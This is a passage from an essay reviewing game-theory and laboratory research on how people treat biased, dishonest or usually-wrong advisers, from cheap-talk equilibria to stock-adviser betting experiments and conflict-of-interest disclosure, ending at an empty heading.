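Most advisers want some of what their listeners want. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium such an adviser can tell the listener only which range the truth falls in, and that the ranges get coarser as the two sides' interests move apart.

Suppose the safe daily dose of the preservative is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 mg. Ruth wants to take exactly the safe dose, and the adviser wants her to take 12.5 mg more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the dose she takes and the dose that side prefers. The adviser cannot credibly name an exact figure. If Ruth took his figures at face value, he would add 12.5 mg to the safe dose. If she subtracted 12.5 mg to correct for this, he would add more.

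But he can credibly tell her whether the safe dose is above or below 25 mg. Ruth would then take the middle of that range, which is 62.5 mg if the safe dose is above 25 mg and 12.5 mg if it is below. If the safe dose is 20 mg, the adviser would like her to take 32.5 mg, which is closer to 12.5 than to 62.5, so he has no reason to lie. If it is 30 mg, he would like her to take 42.5 mg, which is closer to 62.5, so he tells the truth. If he wanted her to take only 5 mg too much, he could credibly tell her which of three ranges the safe dose is in, divided at about 13 mg and 47 mg. If he wanted her to take at least 25 mg too much, nothing he said would be credible.

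So as the adviser's interests move away from hers, Ruth should first follow the advice, then discount it, then ignore it, but never reverse it. When she hears "above 25 mg", her best estimate rises from 50 mg to 62.5 mg, and when she hears "below 25 mg", it falls to 12.5 mg. This assumes that she and the adviser use the words in their ordinary sense.

### An adviser who may or may not be honest

Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, studied markets where investors cannot tell dishonest financial advisers from honest ones. Klumpp (2006), in *Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders*, describes how a dishonest insider makes money. An insider who knows of good news about a share sells it, then falsely announces bad news. The price drops, the insider buys the shares back cheaply, and the price rises when the good news comes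 out. According to Klumpp's account of Benabou and Laroque's result, investors who understand this will believe a lone insider only if there is a significant chance that the insider is honest, or if the insider has to speak repeatedly and so has a reputation to build.

Even a long record may not expose a liar, because an honest adviser also makes mistakes. Suppose an investor is 90% sure that an adviser is honest. An honest adviser's tips are right 80% of the time, and a dishonest one's are wrong 80% of the time. After one wrong tip, the investor should still be 69% sure that the adviser is honest. After a second wrong tip in a row, that falls to 36%. If honest advisers never made mistakes, a single wrong tip would prove the adviser dishonest. Benabou and Laroque conclude that dishonest advisers can manipulate a market repeatedly without investors ever fully finding them out.

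A dishonest adviser also has reasons to tell the truth some of the time. Sobel (1985) showed in *A Theory of Credibility* that such an adviser can benefit from building a reputation with accurate information and then exploiting it. If the adviser told the truth on nine small questions and lied on one large one, someone who reversed every answer would be right only on the large one.

Competition between self-interested sources can also make them more truthful. Klumpp shows that when many informed traders speak, each has too little influence on the price to gain by lying. A trader with good news does best to buy first and then report it truthfully. Listeners can trust these traders about whether the news is good or bad, but not about how sure they are, because every buyer wants to sound certain.

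### What senders and receivers do in experiments

*Deception* (Gneezy, 2005) introduced an experiment much like the game with the boxes. A sender sees how much money two options would pay each player. One option always pays the sender more, and the other pays the receiver more. The sender tells the receiver that one of the options will earn the receiver more, and the receiver then chooses. About 80% of Gneezy's senders expected the receiver to follow their message, and the share of receivers who did so was not significantly different, according to *Deception through telling the truth?!* (Sutter, 2007).

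Sutter repeated the experiment in Germany with 285 pairs, and 72% of receivers followed the message. The messages were barely worth following, since about 46% of them were lies. But Sutter told receivers nothing about the possible payments, so they had no particular reason to think the sender wanted to mislead them. The 72% therefore reflects how far people trust a stranger by default, and is weak evidence of how they treat someone they suspect of lying.

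Many of Sutter's senders told the truth hoping that the receiver would not believe it. In the two versions where senders could gain only €1 from the receiver's mistake, 44% of truthful senders expected the receiver to choose the other option. In the version where they could gain €10, 79% did. These senders might have just disliked lying, so Sutter ran the experiment again with teams of two or three people and filmed the senders' discussions. Of 68 sender teams, 52 told the truth, and 37 of those expected the receivers to choose the other option. On film, 34 of the 37 argued that they would earn more by telling the truth because the receivers would invert the message.

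The trick usually failed, because receiver teams followed the message 59% of the time. Sender teams would have earned more, on average, by lying. Some teams noticed that receivers might anticipate the trick, that senders might then anticipate the receivers, and so on, but all of these teams still told the truth. Sutter also notes that the trick may depend on there being only two options. With three, a sender who wants the receiver to pick option B can't just make them distrust option A, because they might pick option C.

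Some receivers ignore the message. Sutter cites an experiment by Hurkens and Kartik in which about a third of receivers chose the same option whatever the sender told them. Only one sender in 30 expected this.

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested how people respond to a message when they know the sender's motive. In each round a sender, usually a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, saw a number that was equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9 and earned more the closer it was to the truth. The sender earned most if the receiver's choice was too high by a fixed amount, which both players knew. When that amount was 4, the only equilibrium was babbling, where messages carry no information, so receivers should have ignored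 them and always chosen 5.

Instead, senders revealed more than they should have, and receivers trusted them more than they should have. In equilibrium, the correlation between the true number and the message would be zero, but it was 0.39. The correlation between the message and the receiver's choice would also be zero, but it was 0.54. Across 580 rounds, receivers chose too high a number after every message except "1":

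| Message | Times sent | Average true number | Receivers' average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Cai and Wang looked more closely at 32 participants who played 31 rounds each. As receivers, 3 of them believed the messages, 11 ignored them and always chose 5, and 9 came close to the best response to senders' actual behavior. Another 3 were what Cai and Wang call "inverters", who assumed that senders had added 4 and mostly subtracted it. The remaining 6 fitted no pattern. An inverter who heard "7" chose 3, lower than the 5 they would have chosen with no message, so they moved in the opposite direction from the message. They were right to go lower, because the true number averaged only 4.1 when the message was "7". Senders with high numbers mostly said "9", so "7" was a sign of a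 lower number, much as a lukewarm endorsement is a sign of a low opinion. Inverters still chose a high number when they heard "9".

Given how the senders behaved, a receiver who believed every message would earn about 58 points a round on average. Ignoring the sender and always choosing 5 would earn 72, as would inverting the messages, and the best response would earn 77. So inverting gained almost nothing over ignoring the sender, even though the senders played far from perfectly.

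The 31 rounds of practice did not make receivers less trusting. But Cai and Wang point to an earlier experiment, by Blume and others, in which receivers did become less gullible. It lasted 60 rounds, and the players could see a history of how others had played. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, studied Taiwanese participants and again found that messages revealed more than they would in equilibrium. A common explanation, described by Lafky, Lai and Lim, is that people start by assuming others tell the truth and then second-guess each other for only a few steps, so some of the initial trust remains.

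### Do public experts adapt to people who distrust them?

One objection is that public experts rarely change their position to outwit their audience. A health agency wouldn't call a vaccine dangerous to get people who distrust the agency to take it. Its statements reach millions of people, and most of them take those statements at face value, so a lie aimed at the distrustful would mislead most of the audience.

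The objection is largely right, and it means that a minority could in principle profit from reversing a liar. If Victor has to name one box to a hundred people at once, lying is his best choice as long as more than half of them follow him, so the few who reverse his advice will keep winning. In the €10 version of Sutter's experiment, 59% of the messages were lies, so a receiver who knew this could have picked the better option 59% of the time by reversing. Reversing stops working only when enough people do it, or when the liar can speak to the reversers separately. A liar can also easily switch to telling the truth. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* lists audits, penalties and an aversion to lying among the possible drawbacks of lying, and a liar whose audience reverses everything can avoid them by making this switch.

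However, Victor wants his listeners to be wrong no matter where the money is, and few people suspect experts of that. Ruth suspects only that the toxicologists want the preservative approved, which is a reason to ignore their verdict, not to believe the opposite. Experts who would hold the same position regardless of the facts have this kind of bias too, so their refusal to change position gives her no reason to believe the opposite.

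Experts, including honest ones, do adapt in subtler ways. Morris (1997) modelled a policymaker who is unsure whether an adviser is honest or always wants the same outcome. A biased adviser sometimes argues against that outcome to gain trust for later. An honest adviser may also avoid recommending it, even when it is the right choice, to avoid looking biased. Morris's example is a social scientist who is not racist but whose honest recommendation on one issue is the same as that of many racists. She may recommend something else so that the policymaker will listen to her in future. In this model the policymaker may learn nothing from the adviser, particularly when the decision is minor. But whenever the adviser's recommendation is informative, the policymaker should move towards it, even if a biased adviser would have recommended the same thing.

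## Laboratory tests with advisers who are usually wrong

Unlike a deliberate liar, an adviser with a fixed error rate does not change tactics, so anyone who learns the rate can keep using it. If a stock adviser is right 25% of the time, a listener who always does the opposite will be right 75% of the time, the same as if she had followed an adviser who is right 75% of the time. Psychologists have created such advisers in the laboratory, setting the error rate and letting participants discover it. People who see an adviser fail repeatedly mostly bet against him, though slightly less readily than they follow an equally informative adviser who is usually right. But when people choose whom to consult, most prefer a source that guesses to one that is usually wrong.

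### Betting against a stock adviser

In *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking*, Leong and Zaki (2017) analysed the bets that 26 people from the Stanford community placed on three financial advisers. Each adviser was represented by a photograph and predicted whether an invented stock would rise or fall. One was right 75% of the time, one 50% and one 25%, but participants did not know this at the start. Before each prediction, they bet on whether the adviser would be right or wrong. Then they saw the prediction and what the stock did. A correct bet earned 10 points, worth 10 cents, and a wrong bet lost 10 points.

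Participants bet before they saw the prediction, so their own opinion of the stock could not help them, and the bets measure only how far they trusted the adviser. Each participant saw 36 predictions from each adviser, enough to tell an adviser who is usually wrong from one who guesses. An adviser who is right 25% of the time is nearly three times as likely as one who guesses to get exactly two of his first eight predictions right, and more than 100 times as likely to get exactly nine of 36 right.

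On average, participants bet on the 75% adviser 84% of the time, on the 50% adviser 67% of the time and on the 25% adviser 23% of the time. They therefore bet against the worst adviser 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from people who ignored him and tossed a coin, and the 100% expected from people who knew his error rate and wanted to earn as much as possible. At 77%, about 64% of their bets involving him would be correct. If they always bet against him, 75% would be.

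That shortfall doesn't by itself show that people are bad at reversing advice, because they needed some rounds to learn which adviser was which, and people seldom choose the likelier option every time, even when that is the best strategy. They also fell short with the good adviser, whom they backed 84% of the time instead of always. Comparing the two advisers is fairer because they were equally informative. Participants backed the good one about 6 percentage points more often than they opposed the bad one, with a 95% interval from 0 to 12 points.

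In the next phase, participants predicted a new stock themselves after hearing one adviser's forecast. They could also use the stock's recent trend, since a rising stock tended to keep rising. In the first phase, when participants had only the trend, reading it perfectly would have made them right about 60% of the time. An adviser who was wrong 75% of the time was a much better guide, because the opposite of his forecast was right 75% of the time. If the trend gives a stock a 60% chance of rising and this adviser says it will rise, the chance that it rises is only 33%, assuming his mistakes are unrelated to the trend.

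Leong and Zaki estimated how much weight participants gave to each piece of information, on a common scale where a negative number means that they moved away from the advice:

| Information | Weight in participants' predictions |
|---|---|
| Adviser who is right 75% of the time | 1.42 |
| Adviser who is right 50% of the time | 0.45 |
| Adviser who is right 25% of the time | −0.97 |
| Recent trend of the stock | 0.37 |

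The −0.97 is clear evidence that participants reversed the advice. Researchers who study the weight of advice usually discard such answers. Still, the bad adviser moved participants only about two thirds as much as the good one. They also lost money by giving roughly equal weight to the trend, which was real evidence, and to a man who was guessing.

At the end, participants estimated how often each adviser had been right. Their average estimates were 81% for the good adviser, 21% for the bad one and 58% for the third. The good adviser was therefore 31 points above chance and the bad one 29 points below, so by the participants' own estimates the two were almost equally informative. Yet they had used the good adviser's forecasts more. One explanation is that going against advice is harder than following it, even for people who know the advice is usually wrong. But participants gave these estimates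 after hundreds of rounds, and they may have been less sure about the bad adviser earlier.

### What people expect before they have any evidence

Leong and Zaki fitted two learning models to the bets to find out why participants overrated the adviser who guessed. In both, a participant starts with an expectation about how accurate an adviser will be and updates it after every prediction. In the first model, she updates by Bayes' rule. In the second, she has a confirmation bias and partly explains away results that contradict her expectation. The more strongly she expects an adviser to be good or bad, the more she explains away.

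Suppose an adviser is right either 75% or 25% of the time, and Ruth is 90% sure he is the good kind. She therefore expects him to be right 70% of the time. If he makes a mistake, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence that he is good from 90% to 75%. In the biased model, she treats the mistake as if there were a 20% chance that it was a success, because her expectation is 20 points above 50%, so her confidence falls only to 83%.

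The biased model fitted better for 19 of the 26 participants. According to this model, they started out expecting an adviser to be right about 62% of the time. The result depends on both the bias and this initial optimism. Without the bias, 36 rounds would have corrected the optimism, and there would have been no optimism for the bias to preserve if participants had started out neutral.

Under the same model, a person who begins by distrusting an adviser should be slow to notice his successes. If Ruth is 90% sure that an adviser is the bad kind and he makes a correct prediction, her certainty drops to 83% instead of 75%. This may describe people in low-trust environments, but participants in the first experiment mostly began with too much trust.

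A second experiment, with 30 people, varied the starting expectations. Each of four advisers had a star rating that supposedly reflected his past performance, and participants had to memorise the ratings before continuing. The four-star adviser was right 75% of the time and the one-star adviser 25%. The three-star and two-star advisers guessed.

| Share of bets on the adviser | Right 75% of the time | Right 50% of the time | Right 25% of the time |
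|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings (first experiment) | 84% | 67% | 23% |
| Ratings chosen by the researchers | 90% | 76% with three stars, 42% with two | 20% |
| Average ratings from earlier participants | 90% | 65% | 15% |

Participants who saw two stars were no longer too optimistic, and their expectations were close to the truth. They ignored the two-star adviser. They bet on him 42% of the time, which the researchers could not distinguish from 50%. When they predicted the stock themselves, they agreed with him 48% of the time, and his forecasts had no measurable weight in their predictions. At the end, they estimated his accuracy at 50%. They followed the three-star adviser 74% of the time, although he was no better.

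Ratings made much less difference to how people treated the adviser who was usually wrong. Participants bet on him 20% of the time when he had one star, against 23% when he had no rating. They may have taken one star to mean "poor" rather than "reliably wrong". According to the fitted model, participants who saw the one star initially expected him to be right 43% of the time, barely worse than guessing, so they still had to learn from experience that his forecasts were usually wrong. When participants predicted the stock themselves, the one-star adviser's forecasts had a weight of −0.50 and the four-star adviser's had a weight of 1.04, so the bad adviser again had less influence.

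A third experiment tested whether people could learn what to expect from advisers by reading other people's reviews. A hundred people recruited through Mechanical Turk did a shorter version of the task and rated the advisers from one to five stars. On average, they gave the 75% adviser 3.95 stars, the guesser 2.97 and the 25% adviser 1.98. Leong and Zaki then showed these averages to a second hundred people, who became more confident about all three advisers. They bet against the usually wrong adviser 85% of the time, the highest rate of reversing in any of the experiments. But they also bet on the guesser 65% of the time, compared with 58% in the first group. People evidently read a rating in the middle of a five-star scale as a mild recommendation, although a guesser's advice is no help with a yes-or-no forecast.

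People may also reverse advice that is usually wrong less often outside a university laboratory. When participants in the first online group made their own predictions, they followed the 75% adviser 18 percentage points more often than they went against the 25% adviser, compared with 7 points at Stanford. Lack of practice could explain part of the difference, because the online group had only 20 rounds with each adviser in each phase, compared with 36 and 72 at Stanford.

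### Choosing a source that guesses

In Leong and Zaki's betting phase, one of the two buttons was "bet against", so participants didn't have to think of reversing the advice themselves. Naborn, André and colleagues (2023) gave no such hint in *Would You Use a South-Pointing Compass?* They asked 278 people on Mechanical Turk to predict the winner of a baseball game, with a bonus for a correct answer. Participants first chose between two forecasting models, one accurate 50% of the time and the other 30%. They then saw their chosen model's forecast and picked a team.

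Of the 278 participants, 78% chose the model that was right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Anyone who chose the 30% model and picked the team it forecast to lose would have been right 70% of the time. So most participants gave up a 20-point better chance of being right, even though they had money at stake and only two teams to think about.

The 50% model is no better a choice for people who might suspect that the 30% model is only guessing, as a panel with a short record of mistakes probably is. If the 30% model is guessing, the two are equally useless, and if it isn't, the 30% model is the better one to consult. The 50% model would be the better choice only for someone who suspected that the 30% model was about to improve and would mislead anyone who bet against it. Some people who know baseball may also have planned to ignore the forecast. They would have seen no loss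 in choosing the 50% model, though they still missed a chance to do better.

The 22% who chose the less accurate model were probably reversers, since it is hard to see another reason to want a worse forecaster. But their choice doesn't prove that they would bet against the model, and a few may have misread the question.

Naborn and colleagues found the same preference when the advice was about taste or politics. In one study, 203 people rated their agreement with a series of political statements. The researchers made up two advisers for each participant, one who weakly agreed with them and one who strongly disagreed, and asked whom they would contact for an opinion on a new ballot measure. Participants strongly preferred the adviser who weakly agreed. Suppose one friend has voted the same way as Ruth on 60% of past measures and another on 10%. If those rates hold, Ruth will vote the way she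 would have wanted 60% of the time by copying the first friend, and 90% of the time by voting against the second.

This example is about Ruth's preferences, though, not facts. A friend who always votes the other way may want different things but know just as much about what the measure would do. His support for the measure is then a good sign that she would oppose it, but his factual claims about it are not evidence that the opposite is true. A study of political advice can therefore show that people undervalue consistent disagreement without showing how they treat an opponent's factual claims.

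Naborn and colleagues considered three explanations for the preference. The one they found plausible is what psychologists call a positive test strategy, a habit of looking for information that would confirm the idea a person has in mind. Someone who wonders "will I like this film?" looks for a person whose "yes" means yes, and doesn't think of using a person whose "no" means yes. The other two explanations fit the results less well. People might like those who resemble them, but the preference also appeared in forecasting, where the choice is not very social. Or they might think that all agreement is alike while people disagree for many different reasons, so that disagreement tells them less, but the preference appeared even where taste could play no part.

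If this explanation is right, the preference for advisers who agree should weaken when people look for something to avoid. Naborn and colleagues asked 728 people to imagine either choosing a film or rejecting one, and to say whether they would contact an adviser who agreed with them or one who disagreed. Those rejecting a film had a weaker preference for the adviser who agreed. Deliberation also weakened this preference. Both results suggest that many people can infer the opposite of what an adviser says, but often don't think to do so unless something prompts them.

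The evidence comes from a conference poster with a few summary statistics, so it deserves less weight than a full article. A curriculum vitae by André (2024) lists the work as an unpublished paper being prepared for resubmission under the new title *Would you Buy a South-Pointing Compass?* According to the abstract there, the bias also appears when people learn about advisers from experience instead of from a description. If so, repeated feedback does not fully remove the bias. Leong and Zaki's participants also had feedback, but they did not have to choose their adviser, so the two results are compatible. People can learn to bet against a bad adviser they are stuck with and still avoid him when they have a choice.

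### Listening to a source known to be right half the time

People should ignore a source that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, and several of these experiments test whether they do. Leong and Zaki's participants had to discover that an adviser was guessing. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, Vidal-Perez and colleagues told participants how often each source was truthful.

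Their participants repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one paying out 75% of the time and the other 25%. Participants never saw the result themselves. A computerised "feedback agent" told them whether they had won, and some agents lied on a random share of rounds. Agents with three stars always told the truth, those with two stars told it 75% of the time and those with one star 50% of the time. The researchers explained the ratings and quizzed participants on them beforehand. Participants earned a bonus based on what the machines had really paid out.

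The 204 participants in the main experiment learned even from the 50% agent. Vidal-Perez and colleagues measured learning by how much more likely people were to choose a machine again after the agent reported a win than after it reported a loss. In their statistical model, this effect was 1.41 for the agent that never lied, 0.49 for the 75% agent and about 0.25 for the 50% agent. The 104 participants in the other experiment did not clearly learn from the 50% agent.

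Participants knew that the agent told the truth half the time, but nobody told them that this made its reports equivalent to random ones. A source's usefulness depends on how far its accuracy is from 50%, so one that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right. Some participants may instead have thought that usefulness rises steadily with accuracy, so that a source which is right half the time is half as good as one which is always right. The same mistake would explain why people chose the 50% accurate model over the 30% accurate one in Naborn and colleagues' study.

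Vidal-Perez and colleagues also found that people learned more from good news than from bad, and that this bias was larger for less credible agents, relative to how much people learned from them overall. The journal's editors and reviewers thought this result needed further confirmation. People also learned more from the truthful agent when they had just heard from an unreliable one.

None of these agents was wrong more often than right, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have believed the opposite of what a usually wrong agent said. An agent that lied 75% of the time would have been as informative as the two-star agent, and would have made a good test. The results do show that explicit, correct information about a source's reliability is not always enough to make people ignore that source.

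Small children also often trust poor informants. Leong and Zaki cite experiments by Jaswal and colleagues (2010) and by Vanderbilt and colleagues (2014) in which 3- and 4-year-olds could tell which informants had been more accurate, yet still tended to believe one who had been inaccurate. So children can know that an informant is bad before they are able to act on it. Believing the opposite of what the informant says takes one more step, because the child also has to work out what the opposite is.

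### Misleading people and misleading card decks

A human adviser with a reason to mislead poses some of the same difficulty as the strategic liar. In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014) seated 16 pairs of young men across a table from each other. In each of 192 rounds, one man, the player, predicted whether a lottery would come up blue or green. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which were 75 to 25, 65 to 35 or 55 to 45. The other man, the adviser, got a tip about the result that was correct 80% of the time and then held up a blue or a green card.

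The player gained a point for each correct prediction and lost one for each mistake. He earned a bonus if he ended with more than 65 points and a larger one if he ended with more than 115. The adviser earned the most if the player ended with between 35 and 50 points, and a smaller bonus if the player ended with between 95 and 110. So the adviser wanted to help the player at first and then to hold him back. The player knew that the adviser had his own incentives and that they might change, but he didn't know what they were.

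Nine of the 16 advisers followed their payment incentives, helping the player until he reached their best range and then misleading him. Once the player noticed, he could ignore the advice or bet on the other colour, and his score rose again. The adviser then started helping again, hoping to steer him into the second range. Four other advisers helped throughout, and their advice was right 85% of the time.

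The remaining three advisers tried to confuse the player from the start. They mixed truth and lies, as Victor does in the equilibrium of the game with the boxes. Their advice was right 56% of the time, so the player could learn almost nothing from it. These three were the only advisers who reached their best range.

To see how players treated them, Diaconescu and colleagues estimated how much weight each player gave to the advice, with the rest going to the pie chart. If *w* is the weight on the advice, the player's belief that the colour on the card will win is

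$$w \times (\text{estimated accuracy of the advice}) + (1-w) \times (\text{chance of that colour on the chart})$$

The average *w* was 0.39 across all players, but 0.19 for those who faced the three confusing advisers. These players were right to fall back on the chart. Always betting on its more likely colour would be correct 65% of the time on average, so advice that was correct 56% of the time added little.

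The formula also shows why relying on other evidence makes players less likely to reverse the advice. Suppose the adviser holds up blue, the chart gives blue a 65% chance and the player thinks the advice is right only 20% of the time. If he gives the advice a weight of 0.39, he puts the chance of blue at 47% and narrowly bets on green. If he gives it a weight of 0.19, he puts the chance at 56% and bets on blue. By Bayes' rule, the chance of blue is only 32%. A player who ignores the advice can't use it to infer the opposite, even if he is sure it is a lie.

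The same pairs also played a version in which nobody could be deceitful, which is the better test of reversing. The adviser wore a blindfold and drew his card from one of six decks, each of which was right either 80% or 20% of the time. The player could see which deck the card came from and knew that the decks differed in accuracy, but had to find out how. A player who learned them all could have been right at least 80% of the time by following the 80% decks and reversing the 20% decks.

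Players were right 64% of the time, compared with 73% in the game with a seeing adviser. They could have been right 65% of the time using the chart alone, so the decks don't seem to have helped them on average. They also gave the cards less weight than they had given to the human advice, 0.28 against 0.39. This is surprising if the main obstacle to reversing advice is that liars adapt, since a deck of cards can't. But six decks are harder to keep track of than one adviser, and the players seem to have made little use of the good decks either. So the result is evidence that people often fail to learn what they need to know to reverse advice, not that they are particularly averse to reversing it.

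Such games are also limited in what they can show about individuals. Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, had 39 people play a later version of the game twice, two weeks apart. They scored each measure's consistency on a scale where 1 means that people got the same result both times. Players' overall accuracy scored 0.61, but how often they took the advice scored below 0.5, as did most of the estimates from the learning model. Someone who goes against an adviser in one session may therefore not generally do so, and a researcher who wanted to sort people into followers, ignorers and reversers would need much more data on each person.

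### What these tasks leave out

In all but one of these experiments, the advice was about something few participants cared about, such as an invented stock, a lottery or a baseball game. Participants had no opinion to defend, and no political group had taken a position. Naborn and colleagues used a ballot measure, but their advisers were invented and had no party or reputation. The rewards were also small, a few dollars or francs. People who would do the opposite of what an adviser says for 10 cents might be more careful when deciding whether to take a medicine, or they might be less careful because they would have something to fear.

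Except for the men in Diaconescu and colleagues' game, the advisers also had no visible motive. In ordinary life people seldom know an expert's error rate and often judge by motive instead, asking who pays her or whom she votes for. A participant who learns from 36 forecasts that an adviser is wrong 75% of the time has much better reason to do the opposite of what the adviser says than someone who has heard that an expert is biased. On an average round, 77% of participants bet against the worst adviser, so that figure is probably closer to an upper limit on how often people reverse experts for good reasons than to a typical rate. People may also reverse experts for bad reasons, which these tasks were not designed to detect.

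Most important, participants learned the right answer after nearly every forecast. The public rarely gets such feedback about toxicologists or climate scientists, so people need another way to judge them. Jaquiery and Yeung, in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, note that people are more influenced by accurate advisers, but also by advisers who often agree with them. According to *Psychology of advisor choice*, people can use agreement as a substitute for accuracy when they get no feedback. When participants got no feedback in an experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), advisers who agreed with them more often had more influence than equally accurate advisers who agreed less.

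Judging by agreement is sensible for anyone who is right more often than not. Suppose Ruth answers yes-or-no questions about food safety and compares her answers with those of three advisers whose mistakes are independent of hers. They would agree with her this often:

| How often Ruth is right | Adviser right 75% of the time | Adviser right 50% of the time | Adviser right 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
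| 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% |

If Ruth is right 70% of the time, the adviser who disagrees with her most is the one whose advice she should reverse. If she is guessing, she can't judge advisers by how often they agree with her. But if she is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because she believes a few popular myths, then the more accurate an adviser is, the more often he disagrees with her. Without feedback, she would conclude that the most accurate adviser was usually wrong and do the opposite of what he said.

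## How people treat an expert they think is biased

In ordinary life, people usually infer bias from an expert's interests, her politics or the conclusion she reaches. Bias alone is a reason to discount or ignore what an expert says, but not to believe the opposite. In experiments, people mostly discount experts they think are biased, though often by less than they should. Few of these experiments could have detected people coming to believe the opposite, because researchers usually measured trust or acceptance of advice without a baseline for what people would have believed without the expert.

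### Speakers who argue against their own side

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, studied how listeners explain why a speaker takes a position. Participants read about a company that was polluting a river in a small town. The company could clean up at once and risk financial trouble, or change slowly and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor then argued for protecting the river. Some participants learned that he used to be associated with environmental interests, and others with industry. Some also learned whether he was speaking to company workers or to environmentalists and tourism businesses.

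According to Wood's (1978) summary in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, participants were less persuaded by an environmentalist candidate who defended a river than by a former industry man who did the same. They thought the environmentalist was sincere but saw the issue through his own commitments. They thought a candidate who told his audience what it wanted to hear was insincere, and he was also less persuasive. This roughly follows Bayes' rule. An environmentalist would defend the river in nearly any circumstances, so his speech is weak evidence, while a man from industry would probably do so only if the case were strong.

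A speaker who is less persuasive than a surprising one may still be persuasive, so Wood added a comparison group who knew nothing about the speaker. She gave 288 female students an interview with a fictional student, Jim, about restricting pornography on campus. Jim always opposed the reader's own view. Readers outside the comparison group already knew that he was for or against unlimited free speech, which made his opinion on pornography either expected or surprising. Readers moved further towards Jim's view when it was surprising than when it was expected, but neither group moved significantly more or less than the comparison group. Readers who expected Jim's opinion rated him as less objective than the comparison group did.

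Jim therefore lost little or no influence by seeming biased, which suggests that readers discounted his view only mildly, if at all. If they had believed the opposite of what he said, they should have ended up clearly further from his view than readers who knew nothing about him. Similarly, in an earlier experiment that Wood cites, by Koeske and Crano (1968), a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but persuaded people as well as an unknown speaker. However, Wood's readers thought the issue was only moderately important, and they might have resisted more on a subject they cared about.

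Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) showed in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* that people treat bias and dishonesty as separate traits, each of which lowers a speaker's credibility. For example, a father who calls his daughter the best singer in the school may be biased but sincere. Unlike bias, dishonesty could justify believing the opposite of what a speaker says. A survey that asks only whether people "trust" an expert does not separate the two.

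When an expert gives a number, a listener can sometimes correct for the expert's bias and still use the information. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) define a source's expertise as the perceived correlation between its reports and the truth, and its bias as the amount by which people expect its reports to miss in one direction. Suppose Ruth thinks a used car is worth £5,500. The seller's mechanic says £6,500, but she believes he adds £1,500 to every valuation, so she reads this as £5,000 and settles halfway, on £5,250. Her weight of advice is −0.25, which looks like reversing. But if he had said £7,500, she would have read it as £6,000 and gone up to £5,750. Her estimate rises with his, so she is using his advice rather than reversing it.

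### Conflicts of interest

Doctors, auditors and financial advisers often have to tell clients about their conflicts of interest. Nearly every policy on such conflicts relies on disclosure, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah in *The Limits of Transparency*. Disclosure is meant to get people to correct for the conflict.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars. Their advisers had a better look at the jars, but some earned more if the estimates came out high. Even when the estimators knew about these payments, they discounted the biased advice too little. Disclosure also led the advisers to exaggerate more. They felt they had given fair warning, and they had a reason to inflate their figures to make up for the discount they expected.

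Suppose a jar holds £10. An adviser with an undisclosed interest says it holds £12, and a listener who believes him guesses £2 too high. After disclosing his interest, he says £15. The listener now trusts him less and takes off £2 for bias, but her new guess of £13 is further from the truth. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on the advisers' two reasons for exaggerating.

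Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosing a conflict of interest helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A patient whose doctor takes fees from a drug company doesn't know whether the doctor is lying, and the doctor may well believe in the drug. Such experiments are a poor guide to how people treat an expert who has a conflict of interest but may be sincere.

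Disclosing a conflict of interest can also lower trust without lowering compliance. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments on medical and financial advice, some with real payoffs. People who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to take it, because refusing would show the adviser that they suspected him. They complied less if the disclosure came from someone else, if they could decide in private, or if they could change their minds later. A researcher would need to record both trust and choices to detect the distrust without overestimating how many people refuse the advice.

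*The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which vested interests also had little effect on belief. Participants read 16 short news articles in which a scientist made a claim and a critic called it debatable. The experiments varied whether the critic specialised in a relevant field and whether the critic had a vested interest. In one article, the critic of a biomedical finding worked for a maker of weight-loss pills.

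In the first experiment, 105 psychology students believed the claim slightly more when the critic had a vested interest, at 6.06 out of 10 against 5.67. This difference was small (Cohen's *d* = 0.21), and the researchers found no such effect in an international online sample of 110 people or in a sample of 105 Australians. The Australians rated critics with a vested interest as less trustworthy than other critics, at 3.96 against 4.95 (*d* = 0.40), but this lower trust did not make them believe the claim any more. A critic's lack of relevant expertise reduced trust more (*d* = 0.93), and it raised belief in the claim in all three samples.

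The students evidently discounted the conflicted critics. If they had taken an attack by an interested party as a sign that the claim was true, they would have believed the claim more than people who read it without any critic. Van Antwerpen and colleagues had no group that read the claim alone, so they cannot rule this out, but a rise of 0.39 points is what one would expect if the students gave the objection less weight. People in the other two samples seem to have given a conflicted critic about as much weight as an independent one.

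### An expert's politics

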